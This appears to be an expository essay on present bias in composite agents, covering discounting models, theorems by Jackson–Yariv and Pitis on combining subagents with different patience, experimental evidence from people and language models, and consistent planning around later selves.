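# Precommitment and self-modification in present-biased composite agents

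## Present bias, later selves and subagents

Present bias is greater impatience about a delay that starts now than about the same delay starting later. A present-biased saver plans to start saving next month, then puts it off another month when the time comes. Economists have written about such agents since the 1950s, nearly always with people in mind. People who foresee the problem can plan around their later choices or restrict them, but they cannot do much to change how they weigh the future. A software agent perhaps could. What would an agent do if it could change itself and knew that it would abandon its own plans?

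Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, asked a version of this question about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability. They knew of no earlier model of an agent that disagrees with its future self and can change its own preferences to end the disagreement. They attributed this gap to the fact that people mostly can't change their preferences this way.

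The question gets harder for a composite agent, whose choices combine the preferences of several subagents, each with its own goal and degree of patience. Such an agent can be present-biased even if none of its subagents is, and a change in how it discounts the future will suit some subagents better than others.

### Three ways to discount

A discount function gives the weight an agent puts on a reward, depending on how long the agent must wait for it. For each plan, the agent multiplies each reward by its weight and adds up the results, then picks the plan with the largest total. The discount factor is the weight of one period divided by the weight of the period before it, and a higher factor means a more patient agent.

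Exponential discounting gives an outcome t periods away a weight of δ^t, where δ is a number between 0 and 1, so each additional period of delay multiplies the weight by δ. This form is standard in economics because it is convenient. Miller and Yampolskiy point out that Paul Samuelson, who proposed it in 1937, stressed how arbitrary its assumptions were.

Hyperbolic discounting uses weights of the form 1/(1+kt), which fall steeply at first and slowly later. With k = 1, the weights are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4, so the discount factor is 1/2 for the first period of waiting, 2/3 for the second and 3/4 for the third. Psychologists found curves of roughly this shape in experiments on animals and later on people.

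Quasi-hyperbolic or β–δ discounting is a simpler curve with much the same effect. The present has weight 1 and a period t steps away has weight βδ^t, where β, which is below 1, captures present bias and δ captures long-run patience. With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the weights are 1, 0.665, 0.632, 0.600, so the agent is very impatient about the first period of waiting and quite patient about every period after it. The economists Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak devised the model in 1968 to describe how much one generation cares about the next, and Laibson's *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997) applied it to conflicts within one person. *Delta Matters* (Akagi and Kurashima, 2026) cites estimates for people of about 0.5 to 0.9 for β and 0.90 to 0.99 for δ.

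Miller and Yampolskiy give an example of a preference reversal. An agent that weights a reward t days away by 1/(1+t) learns on Monday that on Tuesday it will choose between 16 immediately and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday, the 16 is one day away and worth 16/2 = 8, while the 30 is two days away and worth 30/3 = 10, so the agent prefers to wait for the 30. On Tuesday, the 16 is worth 16 and the 30 is worth 30/2 = 15, so the agent takes the 16. An exponential agent cannot reverse itself in this way. It compares 16δ with 30δ² on Monday and 16 with 30δ on Tuesday, and multiplying both sides of Tuesday's comparison by δ gives Monday's.

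### Delay, date and consistency

Between Monday and Tuesday the agent learned nothing new and acquired no new tastes; only the present moved. *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (Strotz, 1956), on which most later work builds, separated two reasons for giving a future pleasure a particular weight. A person may value champagne next 26 September because that day is their birthday, or discount it because it is months away. The delay shrinks every day, so a weight that depends on it changes even though the date of the birthday does not.

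Strotz then looked for the discount functions under which an agent sticks to its plan whenever it reconsiders. If the weights depend only on delay, exponential discounting is the only such function. With any other, the agent will abandon its own plan in some choices, because consistency requires the relative weight of two dates to stay fixed as both draw nearer. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, extended the result to artificial agents that act in discrete steps, possibly forever.

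The condition about delay matters much more than the shape of the curve, as Rasmusen (2008) argues in *Some Common Confusions about Hyperbolic Discounting*. He imagines planning in 2008 for his eight-year-old daughter's consumption, discounting by 10% a year up to 2015 and by 5% a year from then until 2025, because he expects her to grow more patient. He will still agree with this plan in 2014, since the 5% rate applies to the years after 2015 no matter when he considers them. He would come to disagree with his earlier plans only if he always applied 10% to the next seven years and 5% to the years beyond. A discount function that attaches its weights to calendar dates, as the plan for the daughter does, is a dated schedule, and it can have any shape without causing a reversal.

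Millner and Heal (2018), in *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, supply the vocabulary for this, and they complain that earlier authors ran three different properties together. Their definitions are easiest to see with two streams of rewards and three rankings of them:

- A: how the agent ranks the streams today, if they start today.
- B: how the agent ranks them today, if they start tomorrow and today's reward is the same either way.
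- C: how the agent ranks them tomorrow, if they start tomorrow.

Time consistency means that B and C always agree, so a plan that is best today is still best when its later steps fall due. Time invariance means that A and C always agree, so preferences over streams timed from the present are the same at every date. Stationarity means that A and B always agree, so at any one date, delaying both streams by a day doesn't change the agent's preference between them. Any two of these properties imply the third. Halevy had already proved this for single dated payments in *Time Consistency* (2015).

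| Preferences | Time-consistent | Time-invariant | Stationary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential, same factor at every date | yes | yes | yes |
| Hyperbolic or β–δ | no | yes | no |
| Dated schedule with uneven rates | yes | no | no |
| Exponential on each day, but with a factor that drifts from day to day | no | no | yes |

The β–δ agent's preferences are time-invariant, meaning that on Tuesday it applies the same discount curve as on Monday but measures delays from Tuesday. This is why its ranking of the same options reverses. To become consistent, it would have to give up either its curve or its time invariance.

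Giving up stationarity does little harm. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz finds some intuitive appeal in time consistency but none in stationarity. A person may care about having wine on day 10 in particular without ever disagreeing about it with the later self who drinks it.

People can be time-consistent without having stationary preferences, and the reverse. Halevy had students choose between $100 immediately and a slightly different sum a week later, then between the same sums four weeks further off, and asked them again once the four weeks had passed. (For most students, the amounts were a tenth as large.) More than half were time-consistent, but a quarter of these violated stationarity, and about half of the inconsistent students had stationary preferences. So much human plan-breaking has some source other than present bias, perhaps an unforeseen need for cash. The agent considered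 here, by contrast, reverses its choices only because of how it discounts.

### Selves and subagents

A present-biased agent can be several agents in two quite different senses.

A self is the agent at one date, with that date's preferences, and only one self is in control at a time. Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals" and compared them to a family of brothers. The eldest controls the yearly income of an estate and cares about all the brothers, though unequally. Each year the eldest dies and the next brother takes over, with his own favourites. Laibson models the same idea as a game in which a consumer who lives for T periods is T players. Each player controls spending in one period and starts with what the earlier players left.

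A subagent is a part of the agent that has its own goal and discount factor and exists at every date. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (Pitis, 2023) considers both the competing interests of one person and a household robot that serves Alice and her husband Bob, who may not be equally patient. Each subagent may discount exponentially and so be time-consistent on its own, but the subagents disagree at every date about what to pursue.

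The same agent can be described both as a series of selves over time and as a group of subagents. A composite agent has a Monday self and a Tuesday self, and both contain the same subagents. The distinction matters when someone proposes changing the agent. If the Monday self makes the whole agent more patient, the Tuesday self loses the freedom to indulge. Any impatient subagent loses it too, and that subagent already existed when the agent made the decision on Monday.

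### Naive, sophisticated and precommitted agents

A present-biased agent's behavior depends on what it expects its later selves to do. In *Doing It Now or Later* (1999), O'Donoghue and Rabin consider two extreme assumptions about these expectations. A naive agent believes that its later selves will share its present preferences and so will follow today's plan. A sophisticated agent correctly predicts its later selves' preferences. The two agents differ only in these forecasts. O'Donoghue and Rabin think real people show elements of both.

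*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) models naive and sophisticated agents as short programs that differ in one number, the delay each uses when simulating its own next choice. Both need this simulation to plan. The naive agent increases the delay by one step, so it evaluates the choice as it looks from today. The sophisticated agent resets the delay to zero, so it evaluates the choice as it will look to the self that makes it. In the paper's illustration, a naive agent, Alice, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a doughnut shop on the way and goes in. Beth, who is sophisticated and has similar preferences, takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

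Naivety can leave an agent with no reward at all. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that gives full weight to rewards at the current step and the next, and none to later ones. It can collect a reward at any step, and the reward grows the longer it waits. At the first step it prefers to wait and collect 2/3 at the second, but at the second it prefers to wait again for slightly more. It waits forever and never collects. They add that such behaviour seems rare in game-playing programs with a fixed horizon, presumably because few games reward waiting like this.

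According to Strotz, an agent that recognises its inconsistency has two remedies. It can plan consistently, choosing the best plan among those that its later selves will actually carry out, or it can precommit, restricting or penalising later choices without changing later preferences. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast before the ship reaches the Sirens. Miller and Yampolskiy illustrate a penalty with someone who wants to play video games today and clean the room tomorrow, and who promises a roommate $1,000 if the room is still dirty tomorrow night. A precommitted agent is one that has taken a step of this kind. Its later self still wants to deviate but is prevented or deterred from doing so. Only an agent with some degree of sophistication has a reason to precommit, because a fully naive one expects its later selves to follow its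 plan.

In a rewrite, the agent goes further and changes its own discounting, so that its later selves have different preferences. If Ulysses had been able to rewrite himself, he could have sailed past the Sirens untied and felt no wish to turn the ship. The rewriting would then stop if the resulting agent were reflectively stable, meaning that it could change its own preferences or decision rule but would choose not to.

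### The work-and-play example

Pitis offers a composite agent simple enough to follow by hand. In every period, without end, the agent either works or plays. It has two subagents:

- The play subagent receives 0.5 for each period of play and nothing for work. Its discount factor is 0.5, so it cares mostly about today.
- The work subagent receives 0.3 for each period of work and nothing for play. Its discount factor is 0.9, so work tomorrow is nearly as good as work today.

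The whole agent values a plan by adding the two subagents' values for it. Permanent play is worth 0.5/(1 − 0.5) = 1.00 to the play subagent, and permanent work is worth 0.3/(1 − 0.9) = 3.00 to the work subagent. The work subagent values permanent work at 0.9 × 3.00 = 2.70 if it starts one period late, and at 0.81 × 3.00 = 2.43 if it starts two periods late.

| Plan | Value to the play subagent | Value to the work subagent | Total |
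|---|---|---|---|
| Always play | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Always work | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play once, then always work | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play twice, then always work | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play once and then work forever. A second period of play would lower the total from 3.20 to 3.18.

Comparing the periods one at a time shows why. Today, play adds more to the total than work does (0.5 against 0.3). Seen from today, work tomorrow adds 0.27 (nine tenths of 0.3), slightly more than the 0.25 from play (half of 0.5). For the day after, work adds 0.243 and play adds 0.125, and the ratio of work to play keeps growing from there.

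So the agent plays today and intends to work from tomorrow on. If it is naive, it expects to follow this plan. But tomorrow play again adds 0.5 and work 0.3, and the table of plans is the same as the day before, so the agent plays and puts off work by another day. It repeats this every day and never works. On the first day, the agent valued permanent play at 1.00, lower than any other plan that begins with a period of play. It expected 3.20 from the plan it chose, and could have had 3.00 by starting work at once.

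## How subagents with different discount rates produce a present-biased whole

Each subagent in the work-and-play example discounts exponentially, so neither is present-biased, and each would stick to its plans if it controlled the agent alone. The preference reversal appears only when the agent adds their values together. Subagents that want the same rewards and differ only in patience also produce it.

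*Collective Dynamic Choice* (Jackson and Yariv, 2011) gives the example of a couple, Constantine and Patience, who share every reward and enjoy it equally. Constantine has a daily discount factor of 0.5 and Patience one of 0.8, and they pick whichever option has the larger total value. Offered 10 units of enjoyment today or 15 tomorrow, they compare 10 + 10 = 20 with 7.5 + 12 = 19.5 and take the 10. If both rewards come a day later, the totals are 13 and 13.35, so they wait for the 15.

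Constantine favours the earlier reward in both cases and Patience the later one, but the amounts they stand to lose or gain shrink at different rates as the rewards move further away. When the 10 is available today, Constantine loses 2.5 by waiting and Patience gains 2. When both rewards are a day further off, Constantine's loss halves to 1.25, while Patience's gain falls by only a fifth, to 1.6.

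### Adding exponentials

Suppose that several subagents share all rewards, and that subagent i has discount factor δᵢ and a fixed weight wᵢ in the agent's decisions. The whole then gives a reward t periods away the weight

W(t) = w₁δ₁^t + w₂δ₂^t + …

The whole's discount factor for one more period of waiting is W(t+1)/W(t). This ratio is an average of the subagents' own factors, in which subagent i counts in proportion to wᵢδᵢ^t. An impatient subagent's share of the average falls quickly with delay, so the average drifts toward the patient ones. With factors of 0.9 and 0.5, as in the work-and-play example, and equal weights, the drift looks like this:

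| Delay | Weight W(t) | Patient subagent's share | Discount factor for the next period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 50% | 0.700 |
| 1 | 0.700 | 64% | 0.757 |
| 2 | 0.530 | 76% | 0.806 |
| 3 | 0.427 | 85% | 0.841 |
| 10 | 0.175 | 99.7% | 0.899 |

At long delays, the composite agent is as patient as its most patient subagent. When a distant date arrives, the impatient subagent has half the weight again.

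Jackson and Yariv prove that combining subagents with different discount rates always produces present bias. Whether the whole's discount factor rises or falls with delay depends on a sum over pairs of subagents, in which each pair contributes a positive number times (δᵢ − δⱼ)(ln δᵢ − ln δⱼ). The larger of two discount factors also has the larger logarithm, so no pair contributes a negative amount, and a pair contributes zero only if its factors are equal. The whole is therefore present-biased whenever two subagents with different discount factors both have positive weight. Changing the weights changes the strength of the bias, but removes it only if all the subagents left with positive weight are equally patient.

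The work-and-play agent differs slightly because its subagents want different things. It discounts both goods exponentially, play by a half each period and work by a tenth, so it has no single discount function. The bias appears in its choice between the two goods, where it prefers play today but work on every later day.

Jackson and Yariv show that adding the subagents' values with fixed weights is hard to avoid, though there are other ways to combine preferences. Suppose that the whole values a stream by giving each date some weight and summing, and that it respects unanimity, so it prefers one stream to another whenever every subagent does. Then its weights must be a weighted sum of the subagents' exponential weights. Otherwise, there would be two streams that every subagent ranks one way and the whole ranks the other way.

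### Familiar curves as mixtures

β–δ discounting is exactly a mixture of two exponential subagents. One is wholly myopic, with a discount factor of 0, and the other has factor δ. Give the myopic subagent weight 1 − β and the patient one weight β. Both care about the present, so it has weight (1 − β) + β = 1. The myopic subagent puts nothing on any later period, which leaves βδ^t.

With β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95, the agent behaves as if a wholly myopic subagent held 30% of the weight. The whole's discount factor jumps from 0.665 for the first period of waiting to 0.95 for every later one, because the myopic subagent drops out of the average entirely at the first delay. The earlier estimates for people, with β between about 0.5 and 0.9, would correspond to a myopic share of about 10% to 50%.

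Jackson and Yariv also consider a myopic subagent that gets the same pleasure from any immediate reward, however small. Delay then reduces a reward's value to the whole agent by a fixed amount instead of a fixed fraction. Such an agent would take a small immediate reward but wait for a large one. Jackson and Yariv say this matches experiments by Benhabib, Bisin and Schotter.

Hyperbolic discounting needs more than two subagents. Imagine a continuum of them, with discount factors spread evenly between 0 and 1. Adding up their weights gives

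∫₀¹ δ^t dδ = 1/(1+t),

which is the hyperbolic function with k = 1. For other values of k, the same calculation works if the density of subagents at each factor δ is (1/k)δ^(1/k − 1), which puts more of them near zero when k is large.

A finite group of subagents can closely approximate the hyperbola at short delays. Ten equally weighted subagents with discount factors of 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95 give weights of 0.500, 0.333 and 0.249 to the first three future periods, where the hyperbola gives 0.500, 0.333 and 0.250. At a delay of 100 periods, the group gives a weight of about 0.0006, against 0.0099 for the hyperbola. By then almost all of the group's weight comes from the most patient subagent, which discounts exponentially.

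The combined weights also depend on how the subagents' values are scaled before they are added. A patient subagent gets a larger total from a long stream than an impatient one does, so adding raw totals gives patient subagents more influence. If the values are rescaled so that every subagent gets the same total from a constant stream, the evenly spread group gives weights of 1, 1/3, 1/6 and 1/10 to the present and the next three periods. This curve is steeper than the hyperbola and is still present-biased.

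Hyperbolic discounting does not prove that an agent contains subagents, because a single exponential discounter that is unsure how likely it is to receive a delayed reward can produce the same discount curve. A later section discusses this case.

### Jackson and Yariv's theorem

Could a composite agent escape by using a quite different rule, such as maximising the value that its worst-off subagent receives? Jackson and Yariv's main theorem covers any rule that gives every stream a number and meets these conditions:

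- Common consumption: all subagents judge the same stream. Jackson and Yariv note that this holds literally when the "group" is a set of motives within one person.
- Unanimity, a weak form of Pareto efficiency: if every subagent prefers one stream, the whole prefers it too.
- Time consistency, which they define by two requirements. Putting the same period in front of two streams must not change their ranking, and the ranking must not depend on periods in which the streams are identical.
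- Smoothness: small changes in a stream change its value gradually.

If the subagents all have different discount factors, the only rules that satisfy all four conditions are dictatorial, meaning that the whole adopts one subagent's preferences and ignores the rest.

The proof starts from a result that Tjalling Koopmans published in 1960. Any smooth rule that is time-consistent in this sense must discount exponentially with some single factor δ. Jackson and Yariv then show that δ must be the factor of one of the subagents. Suppose instead that it lies between them, say at 0.7 when the subagents have 0.5 and 0.9. Take a constant stream, add 47 to the first period, remove 140 from the second and add 100 to the third. If value is proportional to the amount, the change is worth:

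- 47 − 70 + 25 = +2 to the subagent with factor 0.5
- 47 − 126 + 81 = +2 to the subagent with factor 0.9
- 47 − 98 + 49 = −2 to a whole with factor 0.7

Both subagents want the change and the whole rejects it, which violates unanimity. The impatient subagent likes the early gain, and the patient one likes the late gain. An agent of intermediate patience dislikes the loss in between more than it likes the two gains. Jackson and Yariv show how to construct such a change whenever δ differs from every subagent's discount factor. A similar construction shows that the whole must also share the tastes of the subagent whose discount factor it adopts.

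This rules out averaging the discount factors as a compromise. Averaging works if there are only two periods, or if every option is a single reward on a single date. The conflict arises only with streams of rewards over three or more periods, where an agent can trade rewards in the middle against rewards at both ends.

Letting the subagents vote avoids assigning numbers to streams, but it creates another problem. Jackson and Yariv consider three voters with discount factors of 0, 1/2 and 1. The table shows how much each voter gains or loses from two altered streams, compared with an even stream.

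| Change in periods 1, 2 and 3 | Factor 0 | Factor 1/2 | Factor 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream Q: +1, −6, +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| Stream R: +2, −6, +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

A majority prefers Q to the even stream, a different majority prefers R to Q, and a third majority prefers the even stream to R, so the agent's preferences would be cyclic. Jackson and Yariv prove that majority voting over unrestricted streams always allows such cycles when at least three voters have the same tastes and no majority of them shares a discount factor.

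### What the theorem assumes about dates

The published version, *Collective Dynamic Choice* (2015), concludes that every efficient and non-dictatorial method of combining utilities "must be time-inconsistent". Millner and Heal, in *Collective Intertemporal Choice* (2016), object that this does not follow from the proof. Jackson and Yariv use "time consistency" for what the first section calls stationarity, which compares two rankings that the agent holds on the same day.

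The proof shows that a whole that respects all its subagents cannot be stationary. Time invariance and time consistency together imply stationarity, so such a whole must lack at least one of them. Jackson and Yariv assume time invariance and therefore conclude that the whole lacks time consistency. They nearly state this assumption in a footnote, where they observe that the two ideas of consistency are similar when an agent evaluates streams in the same way in each period.

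The objection is correct, and it limits the theorem to time-invariant agents. The theorem still applies to the work-and-play agent, which is time-invariant because it adds its subagents' values with the same weights every morning. Without time invariance, the agent could be consistent if the subagents' weights changed in the right way over time, and a later section derives those weights. Millner and Heal add that the subagents' preferences cannot determine whether to keep time invariance or consistency, because an exponential discounter has both and its choices would not reveal which it cares about.

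### Pitis's theorem

The work-and-play example comes from a paper on reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to choose actions that earn it reward. The standard model assumes that rewards are Markovian, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action and never on what happened earlier. Pitis asks whether an agent can combine several objectives of this kind into one. The options are policies, or rules for acting, followed from a given state, and there are four axioms:

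- Rationality under uncertainty: preferences satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so the agent acts as if it maximised an expected value.
- Dynamic consistency: the agent prefers one continuation to another before taking today's action exactly when it prefers it afterwards.
- Pareto indifference: if every subagent is indifferent between two options, so is the whole.
- Two technical conditions: the method must work for any preferences the subagents might have, and each subagent must be able to affect the result.

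If the subagents may discount at different rates, no combined preference satisfies all four.

The main step compares two policies that the agent could follow from tomorrow, after the same action today, and calculates the difference in their value to the whole in two ways. Let D₁ and D₂ be the differences in the policies' value to subagents 1 and 2 tomorrow. By a theorem of John Harsanyi, the first and third axioms imply that the whole's value is a weighted sum of the subagents' values, with the same weights in every state. Dynamic consistency implies that every value, including the whole's, equals today's reward plus a discount factor times tomorrow's value. Today's reward is the same under both policies, so it cancels when we subtract one policy's value from the other's.

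Splitting the whole into subagents and then discounting each by its own factor gives w₁γ₁D₁ + w₂γ₂D₂, where γ₁ and γ₂ are the subagents' discount factors. Discounting the whole by its own factor γ and then splitting it gives γ(w₁D₁ + w₂D₂). The two results must be equal for every pair of policies. If subagent 2 is indifferent between two policies and subagent 1 is not, D₂ is zero and the equation reduces to γ = γ₁. If only subagent 1 is indifferent, the equation reduces to γ = γ₂. The work-and-play agent's subagents have discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9, so no single γ satisfies both conditions.

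Pitis's result covers cases that Jackson and Yariv's does not. The subagents can have separate goals, and the Pareto condition is so weak that the whole could give negative weight to one subagent's preferences. Pitis wants to allow for this in case one of the parties is a sociopath. However, the proof relies on the theory of choice under uncertainty, which Jackson and Yariv's proof does not need.

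The theorem also relies on an assumption like the one Millner and Heal noticed. No axiom requires preferences to ignore the past, but the proof uses the same weights before and after today's action. Pitis points this out and avoids the theorem's conclusion by letting the weights depend on the agent's history. Pitis's practical criticism is that earlier work in reinforcement learning merged tasks by assuming equal discount factors, which remove the conflict, without justifying the assumption.

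### Evidence from people

Groups whose members differ in patience are easy to find. Jackson and Yariv mention married couples. Women live longer than men and tend to marry older husbands, so spouses have reason to value savings differently. By one estimate from Canadian data, the wife of a 65-year-old man has about 50% more expected years of life remaining than he does.

How people combine such preferences is harder to observe. Jackson and Yariv studied it in an experiment published separately as *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab* (2014). Sixty people at the University of California, Los Angeles, made 38 choices each, and every choice set the payoffs for a group of three others. After each round, the computer paired participants at random, and each received what one group member would get under their partner's choice.

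Jackson and Yariv assigned each group member a discount factor instead of making anyone wait for real payments. People who choose between payments on different dates may be thinking about interest rates or their bank balance, and they may be present-biased themselves, which would hide the effect of combining preferences. Tokens of three colours stood for three periods, and a member with factor δ could exchange each token for 1, δ or δ² cents, depending on its period. In most sessions, planners saw only the resulting payoffs. In other sessions, they saw the tokens and factors instead and made much the same choices.

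In one pair of choices, two of the members had factors of 0.2 and 0.9, and the third received 80 whatever happened. The planner first chose between 105 tokens in the first period and 160 in the second, and then between the same amounts one period later:

| Choice | Payoffs of the three members | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 105 in period 1 | 105, 105, 80 | 290 |
| 160 in period 2 | 32, 144, 80 | 256 |
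| 105 in period 2 | 21, 95, 80 | 196 |
| 160 in period 3 | 6, 130, 80 | 216 |

A planner who adds up payoffs takes the 105 in the first choice and the 160 in the second. More than a third of the participants made both of these choices. Across three such pairs of choices, 75% of planners were present-biased and only one of the 60 was time-consistent. The others were future-biased or inconsistent in mixed ways. Just under a third chose as if they cared only about the total, and the rest also disliked unequal payoffs to some degree.

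This is good evidence about the rule people use to combine other people's preferences, but weaker evidence about what happens inside a single agent. Most planners saw lists of payoffs with no dates attached, and nobody made a plan and later abandoned it. The present bias follows from adding, which most planners roughly did. Jackson and Yariv suggest that a person may likewise be a collection of motives, though their experiment does not test this. They cite brain-imaging studies that point to parallel systems responding differently to immediate and delayed rewards.

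### Discounting in AI systems

In *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019), Fedus and colleagues built an artificial whole of this kind. They trained game-playing agents to estimate the value of actions under many exponential discount factors at once, then combined the estimates to approximate hyperbolic discounting. The estimates were all based on the same game rewards, so the parts had no separate goals.

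It is less clear how language models discount, because nobody chose a discount function for them. Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had models choose between $1,000 now and $500 to $30,000 after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later sum that a model valued as much as $1,000 now, and they used these sums to plot its discount curve. GPT-4o's curve was close to a hyperbola and far from an exponential. As models got larger, hyperbolas fitted better and exponentials fitted worse, though the comparison excluded models whose answers gave no consistent curve.

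One of the two options was always immediate, so the experiment did not test whether delaying both by the same amount would reverse the model's preference. One can still infer reversals if the model is time-invariant, which is a fair assumption for a model with fixed weights that gets the same question on two different days.

The curve is much weaker evidence for subagents. The model may have learned to answer as people do, who also discount roughly hyperbolically. Pooling the answers could also bend the curve. Jackson and Yariv warn that averaging over people who are all consistent but differ in patience will produce a result that looks present-biased. A language model can answer as many different people would. If some of its answers came from a patient character and others from an impatient one, the pooled curve would look like a mixture even though no single choice had combined the two.

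A single language model can make both patient and impatient choices, depending on the prompt. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh et al., 2025) measured how far models' choices shift between prompts that encourage thinking about the future and prompts that encourage thinking about the present. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini chose later rewards when the prompt was future-oriented. In a composite agent, though, the patient and impatient parts would have to be active at the same time and affect the same decision.

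Researchers also disagree about how patient the models are. In *LLM economicus* (2024), all the models tested discounted money more steeply than people do. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices and found that models discounted less steeply than people. They report the hyperbolic parameter k, where a reward loses half its value after 1/k days. This half-value delay is about 77 days for people, 400 days for the small open model Qwen3-4B and 625 days for the versions of Claude and Gemini that they tested.

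Rios-Sialer and colleagues then searched for the later sum at which the answer changed, trying amounts up to 20 times the immediate one. The same Qwen model appeared far less patient in this test, with an average discount rate (k) about 30 times as high. When it wrote out its reasoning first, it turned down $620 in a week for $31 now, citing "immediate needs or opportunities". In another case it changed its answer when the later sum rose from $924 to $925, even though it gave nearly the same reasons for taking the money now. The researchers conclude that these models lack a stable preference function. If so, a single discount curve, hyperbolic or not, is of little use for predicting how such a model would choose in a different format.

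A related difficulty is that the method *Artificial Finance* (2025) uses to estimate β and δ cannot reveal that the β–δ model is wrong, because any two answers yield values for the two parameters. The answers are the amount X after one period and the amount Y after ten that the tested model treats as equivalent to 100 now. From these, δ = (X/Y)^(1/9) and β = 100/(δX). An agent with β = 0.7 and δ = 0.95 would give about 150 and 239. As a useful safeguard, *EconEvals* (2025) accompanies its measure of patience with a reliability score, which indicates whether the choices reflect a steady tendency or noise.

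The best place to look for subagents would be inside a model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues studied the internal activity of a later version of Qwen3-4B, using several methods that included copying activity from one prompt's run into another's. They traced the model's choices between short-term and long-term options mainly to one group of components in the upper half of the network. Adding a single vector to the activity at some of the layers there pushed the model toward long-term or short-term answers, and the strongest setting multiplied the relative odds of a long-term answer by about 3.4.

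Finding one shared location does not show whether there is one preference or several, because two competing parts could be located in the same components, and the added vector might work by changing the balance between them. It is also hard to generalise from this model. When the prompt set a deadline of one to five years, it mostly chose whichever option was listed first, while the leading commercial models nearly always chose the only option whose reward would arrive in time. A more direct test would offer a model several kinds of reward, because subagents with separate goals, like work and play, would make the whole discount each kind at its own rate.

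## The case that the agent plans around its later selves

A present-biased agent that cannot restrict its later choices or change how it discounts can still predict what it will do. The work-and-play agent's preferences are time-invariant, so it can work out from them what it will want on any later day. A plan it knows it will abandon is not really one of its options. The agent therefore has good reason to treat its later selves like other people whose aims it knows but whose choices it does not control.

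A three-step example from Lattimore and Hutter shows what an agent can gain by planning around its later selves. The agent can take a reward of 4 and then get nothing more, or take 1 and go on. If it goes on, its second self chooses between taking 3 immediately and taking 1 immediately, then 3 at the last step. The first self gives the three steps weights of 2, 1 and 2, so stopping is worth 8 to it, and going on is worth 5 or 9, depending on what the second self does. A naive agent goes on, expecting 9. But the second self gives the two remaining steps weights of 3 and 1. It values the immediate 3 at 9 and the alternative at 6, so it takes the 3, and going on turns out to be worth only 5 to the first self. A sophisticated agent foresees this and stops, which is worth 8 to it.

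If the tempting reward is lowered from 3 to 1, the second self will wait for the later reward, so the first self goes on and gets its 9. The agent switches to this path because one of the rewards on it shrank, which an agent with fixed weights for the three steps would never do. Lattimore and Hutter use a version of this example to prove that planning around later selves is not, in general, the same as maximising under some other discount function.

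Even an agent that could bind itself might prefer to plan around its later selves. Strotz thought that people seldom precommit because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities and will give something up to keep their options open. *A Subgame Perfect Equilibrium Reinforcement Learning Approach to Time-inconsistent Problems* (Lesmana and Pun, 2021) makes a similar point about software that learns while acting on a person's behalf. Its surroundings may change in ways it did not expect, and a plan fixed at the start is then likely to get worse the longer it runs. This argument applies only to events the agent did not foresee, since a fixed plan can include instructions for the others. Lesmana and Pun add that an inconsistent agent's best fixed plan is hard to compute, because the standard step-by-step method does not work and comparing whole sequences of actions quickly becomes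 intractable.

### Strotz's method and Pollak's correction

Strotz called this strategy consistent planning. Later authors kept his idea but not his method of finding the plan. He reasoned that each self controls only a very short interval, so only the slope of the discount function at zero delay matters. He concluded that a consistent planner behaves like an exponential discounter with a constant rate equal to the true discount function's rate at zero delay. For a present-biased agent, this is the highest discount rate at any delay.

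Tyson (2007) recounts in *Management of a Capital Stock by Strotz's Naive Planner* how Robert Pollak showed in 1968 that Strotz's analysis was defective. Strotz had let each self rearrange its consumption within its interval but had fixed the total, so no self ever decided how much to leave to the others. But a self that consumes less leaves more wealth to later selves, who will spend it as they see fit. The value of that wealth to the present self depends on the whole discount function. Strotz had noticed the version in which each self chooses how much to consume, but he set it aside in a footnote as apparently "more complex and less fruitful". To analyze that version, Pollak divided time into periods, solved the last self's problem first, worked backwards from there and then let the periods shrink.

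The two methods can give very different answers. Suppose a composite agent has two equally weighted subagents that share all consumption and discount at 5% and 45% a year, and its satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption. Strotz's method averages the two discount rates, so the agent would consume its wealth at a rate of 25% a year. *Being serious about non-commitment* (Ekeland and Lazrak, 2006) shows that, with this kind of satisfaction, each self actually consumes at a rate of one divided by the area under the discount function. The area is 0.5/0.05 + 0.5/0.45 = 11.1 years, which gives 9% a year, just over a third of Strotz's rate.

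### A game between generations

Phelps and Pollak (1968), in *On second-best national saving and game-equilibrium growth*, applied the idea to a country's saving. Each generation decides how much of the national wealth to consume. It cares about all later generations, but less than about itself, and cannot dictate how much they save. The "second-best" of the title is the most a generation can achieve when it takes its descendants' saving as given. In equilibrium, the saving rate that suits each generation best is the same rate it expects all later generations to choose.

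The same model describes the selves of one agent. A self with wealth W consumes c and leaves W − c, which earns a fixed return, to the next self. Consuming c gives it a satisfaction of ln c. If every later self consumes a fixed share of what it inherits, consumption in each later period is proportional to W − c. Its logarithm is then ln(W − c) plus a constant that today's self cannot affect. The later periods have weights βδ, βδ² and so on, which add up to βδ/(1 − δ), so today's self maximises

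ln c + [βδ/(1 − δ)] ln(W − c).

Setting the derivative to zero gives the share of wealth that it consumes:

c/W = (1 − δ)/(1 − δ + βδ).

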